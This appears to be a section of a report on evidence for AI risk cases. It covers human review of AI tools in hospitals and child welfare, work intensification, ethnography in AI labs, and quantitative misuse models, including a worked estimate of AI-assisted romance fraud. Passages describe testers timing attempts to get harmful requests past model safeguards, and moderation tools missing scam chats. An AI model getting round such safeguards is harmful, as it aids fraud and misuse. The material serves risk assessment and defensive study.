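Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University's hospital, predicts which emergency patients are at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the intended procedure. A nurse monitors the predictions on a tablet and phones the physician responsible for any patient at high risk. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the case until treatment is complete. An independently funded anthropologist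 studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

Phoning the doctors was the difficult part, and they sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When doctors asked why the AI had picked out a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules to repair working relationships that the tool had disrupted. They also developed new routines that made the alerts easier for doctors to accept.

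In *Repairing Innovation*, their Data & Society report on the project, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this "repair work" and report that it was often hidden and undervalued. Their account supports the assumption that human review can make an AI tool useful, but only under conditions missing from the software's specification. Another hospital could install the same model with the same accuracy and get much less from it if its nurses have no time to make the calls or its doctors don't listen. A risk case that counts earlier treatment as a benefit should therefore describe the staffing as carefully as the model.

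### Child-welfare workers who overrode the score

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have access to hundreds of pieces of administrative data about a family, and the county introduced a tool that condenses these into a single risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the score was meant to help when the call itself left the danger unclear. But the county's guidelines strongly encouraged investigating the highest-scoring cases.

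*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises other researchers' findings about a prediction tool used by child welfare workers. The tool's predictions alone would have led to racially biased decisions, but the workers reduced the bias by overriding scores they thought were wrong. They did this with very little information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable and made a collective game of working out how it behaved.

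This is evidence that human review can correct a biased system. But the correction depended on workers being willing to disagree with a score they were supposed to take seriously under the guidelines. If a county disciplined workers whenever a child was harmed after an override, they would probably override less often, and the bias could return without any change to the software. Anyone assessing this safeguard therefore needs to know how the county treats workers whose overrides turn out to be wrong.

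*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, describes a procedure that gives the score less influence at the start. Workers met as a team and heard the full allegation read aloud before one of them, typically the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen showed a score for each child but gave most prominence to the highest in the household, so a larger family had more chances of showing a high score. A score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance, slightly less than even, that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. An observer in the meeting could find out whether the team understood this or treated a 20 as near-certain removal.

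### Language models in the clinic

Language models make human review harder in a new way because they often write the first draft of the text the human is supposed to check. The radiologists had to commit to a judgment before they saw the AI's answer, but a doctor who starts the day with an AI summary of each patient has no such independent view.

*The Daily Dose* (2026) evaluates a system of this kind in cancer radiotherapy. The system emails doctors a daily summary of their patients' records and suggests clinical trials that new patients might join. In an anonymous survey one month after its introduction, 83.6 percent of participants said they used it daily or several times a week, and most of their assessments were favourable. These answers are good evidence of uptake, which a risk case needs to estimate exposure, but not of whether doctors check the summaries against the records. Doctors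 who find a tool convenient may well check it less. A researcher could sit beside a few of them for a week and count how often they open the underlying record.

*Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians about writing notes with language models. Ten of them had tried two models in a pilot at their centre and were interviewed both before and after it. The repeated interviews can separate what clinicians expected from what they experienced. But a clinician who signs a draft after a quick glance may not mention doing so on a video call, or may sincerely remember having read it.

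### A company where AI made work denser

Some workplace harms can occur without any safeguard failing. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025, and published interim findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed work on site two days a week, which comes to roughly 70 days. They also held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that they had begun without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work.

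The researchers found that AI intensified work in three ways. People took on tasks that a colleague would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day had fewer natural pauses. They also kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

The company did not require anyone to use AI. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that workers felt implicit pressure when they saw how much more everyone was producing. Ye describes a cycle in which extra output raises expectations, so that work first done out of enthusiasm becomes the standard. The extra work at this company began with voluntary use, which weakens any argument in an employer's risk case that AI can't overload staff because they choose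 whether to use it.

Ye was most surprised that people spoke of momentum and new abilities when describing their moment-to-moment use of AI, yet some said they felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ratings collected after each AI session could therefore be excellent even among people who are wearing themselves out.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish how much of the change AI caused. A tight product deadline or fear of layoffs could also have made people work through lunch. Interviewees had to compare their current work with their memory of work before AI. The researchers' warnings of burnout and poorer decisions are predictions about where the pattern will lead. Their proposed remedies, such as deliberate pauses before major decisions and protected time without interruptions, have yet to be tested.

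Larger datasets show a similar pattern but are not conclusive. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring software, analysed 9,140 office workers and found that AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer. But busy people may be more likely to take up AI, and a longer span between the start and end of the day can include longer breaks.

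Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) trades depth for breadth, with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its models. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. An ethnographer inside a company would miss this harm because it falls on people who are never hired. But with barely more than one interview per company, readers can seldom compare a manager's account with an employee's. The sample also includes only current customers, so it leaves out companies that tried Claude and stopped using it.

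### Fieldwork inside AI developers

Developers' working conditions matter to a risk case because their staff run the safety tests and interpret the results. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have described weeks-long development pushes that take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Tired staff may skip checks, but a researcher would have to observe them at work to find out whether they do.

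*Nose to Glass* (2020) argued that researchers should spend long periods observing work inside AI labs. Earlier research on responsible AI had relied mostly on interviews with individual practitioners at different companies, although AI development is largely teamwork. The paper pointed out that safety researchers had already used ethnography to study nuclear power, aviation and the petroleum industry. It also predicted the main obstacle, which is that powerful organisations can refuse them access.

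*Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) proposes a more structured version, the ethnographic audit trail. Software teams already keep automatic records of each change to their code. A researcher embedded in the lab would keep a parallel record of the reasons, including which alternatives the team considered, who influenced the choice and what it might mean for users. If a model exceeded a danger threshold in a test, for example, the team might decide that the test was faulty and run another. The published report might give only the second result, but the audit trail would contain the first and the argument for discarding it.

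Wu based the proposal on three months in late 2023 with a small lab at a Swiss-Maltese foundation. The lab was building a system to summarise diplomatic conferences, and its manager worried that the chatbot might mistake a politician's personal opinion for a country's official position, because the search component matched similar passages regardless of context. He treated this as a performance problem and never called it an ethical one, so an auditor who later searched the lab's documents for discussions of ethics could easily have missed it.

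The case also shows the method's weaknesses. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation, though the research was academically independent, and could not keep copies of most of the technical material for publication. Wu also wrote instructions for the summarising model, which helped shape the product under study. Technical skill brought more trust and wider access, which suggests that an outsider who can't program will see less. Wu acknowledges that nobody has yet tested an audit trail of this kind, and that a researcher could not record the context of every small change. A foundation's reporting tool is also developed much less secretively than a frontier model.

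### When access buys silence

A researcher who depends on a company's goodwill has reasons to keep quiet about problems there. The company can end the visit, decline the next one, or delay a paper until it no longer matters. After months on site, the researcher may also be reluctant to embarrass people who have been kind. Companies that admit ethnographers probably have the least to hide, so even honest findings may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

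Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) describes its team's experience of these tensions. The team works with governments, non-profits and companies to assess the effects of their AI systems, and sometimes has to tell them things they don't want to hear. It also worries that its presence could amount to "rubber stamping" harmful systems, so it refuses to certify any system as safe and uses a written template to decide whether a partnership is too risky to accept.

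Some partners told the team that having outsiders present had allowed them to say no or to slow an assessment down. This benefits the public but complicates the evidence. If people behave more cautiously because an ethnographer is there, the findings may not show how the organisation behaves after the ethnographer has left, which may matter for a risk case.

Independent funding helps, as with the anthropologist at Duke, although she also published with the team that built the tool. The terms of publication matter at least as much. The company that supplied data to Chen and Stratton for their study of AI coding tools could review the manuscript only for proprietary information and had no say over its scientific content. An ethnographer could insist on the same terms, plus a deadline for the company's comments. The published account should list any meetings and documents the company put off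 limits. Both sides should also agree in advance whom the researcher will tell about a serious and immediate danger, so that they don't have to interpret a confidentiality agreement during an emergency.

### What one site can establish

A single site can refute a general claim, despite critics' objection that it proves nothing. If a risk case depends on the assumption that professionals who open an AI's result will always take it into account, two departments where they usually didn't are enough to show that the assumption is false. Most assumptions are weaker, for example that reviewers catch most errors, and evidence from one hospital can't disprove a claim about the average. It can still be grounds for requiring a developer to explain why its own customers would do better.

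A study of one site can't show how common a practice is across sites, however long the researcher stays. Lebovitz and colleagues found that one of three departments really engaged with AI, but that doesn't mean a third of all departments do. Even if they had drawn the three at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. The thousand diagnoses they recorded barely narrow this range, because they come from the same three departments.

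Fieldwork is better at revealing a mechanism, which other researchers can then test more widely. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people engage with an AI's answer when it reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other evidence to check it against, and each of these suggestions can be tested. Researchers could also look for signs of the Berkeley findings in data like Chen and Stratton's, which cover 300 million work events, including coding activity and calendar entries. If AI makes work spread into the evening, the times of those events should shift after a firm adopts it. The records wouldn't include a prompt typed over lunch, so they would probably understate the change.

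A well-chosen site makes a single case more informative. The radiology study took place in a well-funded hospital with leading experts and strong professional accountability, where one would expect careful review. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that hospitals with fewer resources and lower standards are at greater risk of careless use. That seems likely, but the carelessness might take a different form. Experts who trust their own judgment can ignore a tool, whereas a less experienced doctor may accept its output without question. Lebovitz and colleagues also consider their findings relevant to judges and military officers, but the same caution applies to those professions until someone has observed them at work.

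Researchers should choose a second site where the proposed explanation predicts a different result. If the breast radiologists dismissed the AI because of time pressure, radiologists at a clinic with half as many patients should examine its suggestions more closely. If they dismiss the suggestions just as quickly, giving reviewers more time is unlikely to fix the safeguard.

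## Combining the evidence in one risk estimate

Observing a workplace can establish how often reviewers actually check an AI system's output. To build a risk case, an assessor has to combine that rate with how many outputs there are, how many contain errors and how much harm each missed error causes. Those figures come from other studies, which have different weaknesses.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

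Murray and colleagues set out six steps for combining the evidence in one risk estimate. The first is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are realistic, have happened before, and where they expect AI to help.

Next they split each scenario into the four factors of misuse, and split the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete. Suppose a romance fraudster wins the trust of 10 percent of the people approached, 40 percent of those agree to pay, and 25 percent of the payments clear before a bank freezes the account. The chance of success is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1 percent. An AI system that doubled the first number alone would raise the chance of success to 2 percent.

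In the third step, they estimate a baseline without AI from past cases and crime statistics and have a specialist check it. To test this kind of check, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and large errors are easier to spot than small ones.

They then pick indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do and in practice are benchmark scores. In the fifth step, experts judge how each factor would change with the score. A typical question is how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then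 revise them individually.

Finally, a computer combines the ranges by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible totals instead of one number. Each draw uses a single expert because some experts guess high on everything, and mixing their answers would make the totals look closer together than they are.

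### Where field data could replace judgement

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies these steps to nine scenarios, which range from invoice fraud by amateurs to theft of weapons designs by state spies and also include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of electricity networks. The fifth step brings in scores from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers tied every factor they re-estimated, including the number of attackers and the damage, to one of these benchmarks.

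The benchmarks are a poor fit for the invoice scheme, the scenario closest to ordinary fraud. The scheme depends on deceiving an employee, which neither benchmark tests, yet it showed the largest increase in risk with the AI of late 2025. Language models standing in for experts produced that estimate, on the grounds that AI could write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Those grounds are reasonable, but they have little to do with scores on hacking puzzles. Better evidence would come from a persuasion experiment to estimate the chance of success and a count of the suspicious emails that companies receive to estimate the number of attempts.

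Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers invited 43 specialists and asked each of the nine who accepted for about 50 judgements per round. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The language models' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' and models' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

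Judgement is therefore least reliable on the factors that lab tests can't measure either. Better field data on the number of attackers and their attempts would probably improve these models more than another hacking benchmark would.

The nine models also assume that every attacker makes full use of AI, that safeguards don't stop them, and that defences stay as they are. Interviews with offenders could replace the first assumption with an estimate of the share of attackers who make full use of AI. There is a separate method for safeguards.

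### How safeguards enter the estimate

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm. They support it with three smaller claims: that only one risk pathway matters, that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep its risk low enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

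The number comes from what they call an uplift model:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected yearly harm, a the number of attempts a year and D the damage per success. The function p(t) is the chance that someone succeeds after investing t hours, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to invest that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

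In the risk estimate, safeguards add to the time a novice needs. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes. The novice still reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but only after those extra hours.

Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and each has a 10 percent chance of success if they put in enough hours and no chance otherwise.

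- Without AI, they need 300 hours, and 5 percent of them will invest that much. This gives 0.5 successes a year.
- With an unprotected model, they need 100 hours, and 40 percent will invest that much. This gives 4 successes.
- With safeguards that cost them another 60 hours, they need 160 hours, and 15 percent will invest that much. This gives 1.5 successes.

The safeguarded model adds one success a year, compared with 3.5 for the model without safeguards. If 30 percent of people persisted for 160 hours instead of 15, the safeguarded model would add 2.5.

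Persistence is thus one of the most important inputs, and in the example it comes from a survey of experts. Studies of past plots and of offenders' forums offer at least some evidence about it. "Expert assessment" is also the only support for several other claims in the argument, including that the test requests resemble what real users would ask. Deployment data could check that claim.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each one cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so if easier success attracts more people, the developer has to start with a higher number.

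The method suits long projects that need many recognisably harmful requests, but not romance fraud, where the individual messages look innocent. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, moderation tools recognised none of the scam conversations, so a fraudster would not need to spend hours evading them.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that risk models should inform safety cases and not be replaced by them. A safety case starts from the claim its writer wants to support, so it can miss a pathway that nobody thought to argue about. An assessor needs a risk model, which works forwards from the source of danger, to know whether the safety case has left anything out.

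### Which method informs which factor

The table covers the four factors for misuse, the share of offenders who use AI, and the three factors for harms without a malicious actor.

| Factor | Methods that can inform it | When the evidence arrives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Forum studies, insider interviews, past cases | Before release for the existing trade, afterwards for newcomers | Misses people who stay off forums and are never caught |
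| Share who use AI | Insider interviews, forum studies, deployment data | After release, or earlier from a previous model | Talk is not use, and open models leave the developer no logs |
| Attempts per actor | Diaries kept by targets, threat reports, deployment data | Weeks to months after release | Counts only the attempts that somebody recognised |
| Chance of success | Uplift trials, experiments that randomise a protection | Trials before release, field experiments after it | Paid volunteers stand in for offenders and victims |
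| Damage per success | Incident records, interviews with victims | Months after the harm | Ashamed victims stay silent |
| People exposed | Deployment data, workplace observation | From the first day of use | Heavy users dominate the logs, and people without accounts are missing |
| Chance of harm per person | Field and natural experiments, diary studies | Weeks to years after release | Dependent users refuse to join or drop out |
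| Severity | Accounts from users and families, diary studies | After the harm | The worst cases come forward |

The chance of success is the only factor that a developer can measure well on a new model before release, which is probably why so many risk estimates concentrate on it. An assessor who has no evidence for another factor should enter a wide range in its row and state that the evidence is missing, because leaving the factor out amounts to assuming that AI doesn't change it.

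### A worked fraud estimate

The illustrative calculation below starts with the imaginary trade from the beginning of the report, in which a thousand fraudsters cause $10 million of harm a year without AI.

In the week-long texting trial by Gressel and colleagues, 46 percent of volunteers did what the AI partner asked, compared with 18 percent for the human partner, a ratio of about 2.6. Applying that ratio to every conversation gives $25.6 million a year.

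But AI doesn't run every conversation. If it runs 20 percent of them, the multiplier is

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 2.6 ≈ 1.3

and the harm is $13.1 million. Most of the frightening increase has gone, although the trial's result is the same.

AI might also let each fraudster approach more people. If f is the share of fraudsters who hand their chats to AI, k is how many times more people each of them then approaches, and r is the trial's ratio, the multiplier becomes

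(1 − f) + f × k × r

The trial's ratio is very uncertain, because only about ten volunteers complied with the AI and four with the human. Depending on how many complied with both, an approximate 95 percent interval could be as narrow as 1.2 to 5.3 or as wide as 0.8 to 8. The table uses the wider interval.

| What varies | Values | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | f = 20%, k = 1, r = 2.6 | $13.1 million |
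| Share of fraudsters using AI | 5% to 80% | $10.8 million to $22.4 million |
| The trial's ratio | 0.8 to 8 | $9.6 million to $24.0 million |
| Approaches per fraudster using AI | 1 to 5 times as many | $13.1 million to $33.6 million |
| Share and approaches together | 5% and 1 time, to 80% and 5 times | $10.8 million to $104 million |

When each input is varied alone, attempts change the estimate most. The largest unknown overall is the number of conversations that AI runs, which depends on both adoption and attempts, and a trial can't measure either. With $1 million to spend on research, I'd be inclined to put interviews with people who have left the trade ahead of a larger trial.

 

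That order would change if AI already ran most of the conversations. If 80 percent of fraudsters used it to approach five times as many people, ratios from 0.8 to 8 would give estimates from $34 million to $322 million, so a better trial would be well worth its cost.

The inputs may also depend on each other. Suppose adoption is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent, and AI is equally likely to leave the number of approaches unchanged or multiply it by five. If the two are independent, the four combinations average $38 million. If fraudsters adopt AI widely only where it multiplies their approaches, only the lowest and highest combinations occur, and the average is $57.5 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their models, which do not account for the likelihood that more attackers will try an attack once it succeeds more often.

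The trial measured whether volunteers would install a harmless app, not whether they would lose money. If AI raised the rate at which people send their savings by only a fifth, 20 percent adoption would add $400,000 to the yearly harm instead of $3.1 million.

The bottleneck at the final stage of the fraud could matter more than any of these inputs. If senior staff could handle only 20 percent more victims, the harm would stop at $12 million.

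### When a search finds nothing

Assessors often have to interpret data, such as a set of logs, that contain no cases of some harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 independent observations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 0.3 percent. For other sample sizes, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of observations.

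Even a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30,000 cases a day in a product with ten million daily conversations. The bound assumes that the observations are independent and that the reader would have recognised a case. If 100 users supplied ten very similar conversations each, the sample is worth little more than 100 observations, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. If the reader misses half of all cases, the 0.3 percent bound doubles to 0.6 percent.

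The other rule is for a search that might find nothing even if the thing is common. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that fraudsters widely use a certain AI tool. A search of their forums finds no mention of it. The assessor believes such silence has a 50 percent chance if use is widespread, because successful fraudsters keep quiet, and a 95 percent chance if it is not. The updated belief is

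(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 18 percent

The forum's silence is weak evidence against widespread use. If widespread use would leave the forum silent only 5 percent of the time, the estimated probability of widespread use would fall from 30 percent to about 2 percent. It would stay at 30 percent if silence were equally likely whether or not use was widespread.

The weak point in this estimate is the 50 percent, which is a guess. An assessor can check it by searching the same forum for tools that court records later showed to be in wide use. If half of those tools never came up, 50 percent is about right.

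### Studies that conflict and sources that share a bias

Studies that seem to conflict often measure different things. For example, open persuasion by chatbots had an effect of 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion had an effect of one point. Averaging them would give 11 points, which describes neither kind of persuasion. An assessor should use the figure that matches the threat model.

When two studies measure the same thing and chance could explain the gap between their results, it is reasonable to take a weighted average that favours the more precise study. When the gap is too wide to be explained by chance, it is better to run the calculation once with each result. Suppose a second scam trial found that AI was no more persuasive than a person, a ratio of 1, and that the company accepts at most $20 million of harm a year. With 20 percent adoption and no extra approaches, the estimate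 is $13.1 million using the first trial and $10 million using the second, both within the limit. With 80 percent adoption and five times the approaches, the estimates are $104 million and $42 million, both over it. The company needs to work out which trial is right only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit.

Agreement between sources can mislead too. Threat reports, police records and incident databases all depend on somebody noticing the crime, so they can all miss the same competent fraudsters. Experts who have read the threat reports add little when they repeat them. In the forum example, a second, independent search with the same odds would lower the assessor's belief from 18 to about 11 percent, but the belief should hardly change if that search covered a forum with the same members.

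Analysts can check whether sources miss the same people by listing who could never appear in each one. Sources that do deserve roughly the weight of one source between them. The most useful source to add is then one with a different gap. For example, diaries kept by bank customers can record approaches by fraudsters whom no investigator has noticed.

### Evidence that ages

Evidence goes out of date at different speeds. In an uplift trial, for example, the AI group's result becomes outdated much faster than the control group's.

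The scam trial used a model from early 2025. Newer models are probably at least as good at conversation, so the old result is more likely to underestimate that skill than to overestimate it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the harm estimate, because banks, safeguards and the public's suspicion have changed as well.

Adoption figures probably go out of date fastest. If 5 percent of fraudsters used AI at the time of a study and the share doubled every six months, it would reach 40 percent after 18 months. In the worked example, with no extra approaches, the multiplier would rise from 1.08 to 1.62, but the risk case would still use the old number. The risk case should therefore state, for each input, the date of the data, the model version and the direction in which the input has probably moved since. Widening the range in that direction is usually better than discarding the study.

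The nine cyber models need the same treatment. Their setting for current AI relies on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an agent built on o3, and newer systems have long since surpassed both. An advantage of the method is that an assessor can enter a higher benchmark score without repeating the expert study. But a new score doesn't update what the experts believed about criminals in 2025.

### When to reopen a risk case

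British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers have had time to learn how they go wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They want developers to maintain a safety case from a system's design to its retirement, and criticise AI researchers for concentrating on its release.

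The estimate is easier to maintain if the developer works out in advance which findings would change the decision. In the worked example, if AI doesn't increase the number of people each fraudster approaches, the estimate exceeds the $20 million limit once 64 percent of fraudsters hand their chats to AI. If AI lets each of those fraudsters approach five times as many people, the threshold falls to 8.5 percent. The developer should therefore reconsider the decision if a credible interview study finds 10 percent adoption and a fivefold rise in approaches, even if nobody has yet recorded any extra losses.

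Some findings should reopen a case without any calculation, because they show that an assumption the argument depended on is false. One documented attack by a route the threat model left out is enough. So is an observation that the staff who were supposed to check an AI's answers approve them without reading them.

Murray and colleagues point out that somebody should also review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't change. Reviewers would have to consider whether late reporting or better defences explain the difference before concluding that the estimates are wrong. A predicted rise of 30 percent is much harder to test this way, because fraud losses can vary that much for other reasons.

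The developer also has to act in time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards and found that the risk took three months to cross their limit, so they judged that a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough. That month starts when the developer identifies the problem. If the first sign is an incident report that arrives after ten weeks, a repair that takes the full month will come too late. A developer that relies on slow field evidence therefore also needs a faster way to detect failures, such as the continuous safeguard testing that Clymer and colleagues include in their example.

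### Whether numbers give false precision

Critics of such estimates can fairly object that the result of multiplying guesses is still a guess, even though it looks like a measurement. A reader may remember "$13.1 million" and forget that the adoption figure was invented.

Two of the nine cyber models illustrate the danger: their estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attributes this partly to the language models' predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the language models also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, and so left out the rare large losses that had raised the baseline average. These overconfident ranges helped turn an increase into a decrease, or at least made it impossible to tell whether the risk had risen or fallen.

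Confidence in a whole argument is just as hard to quantify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model can't help cyberattackers. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, one would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. With 90 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion drops to 48 percent. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them, so several separate lines of evidence for the same claim would raise confidence. Even so, few findings in field research deserve 99.3 percent confidence.

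Someone who avoids numbers and writes that AI "significantly" increases fraud is still making assumptions about adoption and attempts, but nobody can check what they are. The worked example is useful mainly because it shows that the scam trial, the most striking evidence, is not the input that matters most. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case even when the resulting figure is hard to defend.

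A sensible compromise is to report the fraud estimate as between $10 million and $100 million a year, depending mostly on how many conversations AI runs. That range is precise enough to decide what to study next and whether a $20 million limit is in doubt, but an estimate this uncertain couldn't certify that a catastrophe is rarer than one in a million. Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers don't fully understand the inner workings of AI models, so they can't yet give such guarantees, even with a more elaborate calculation.
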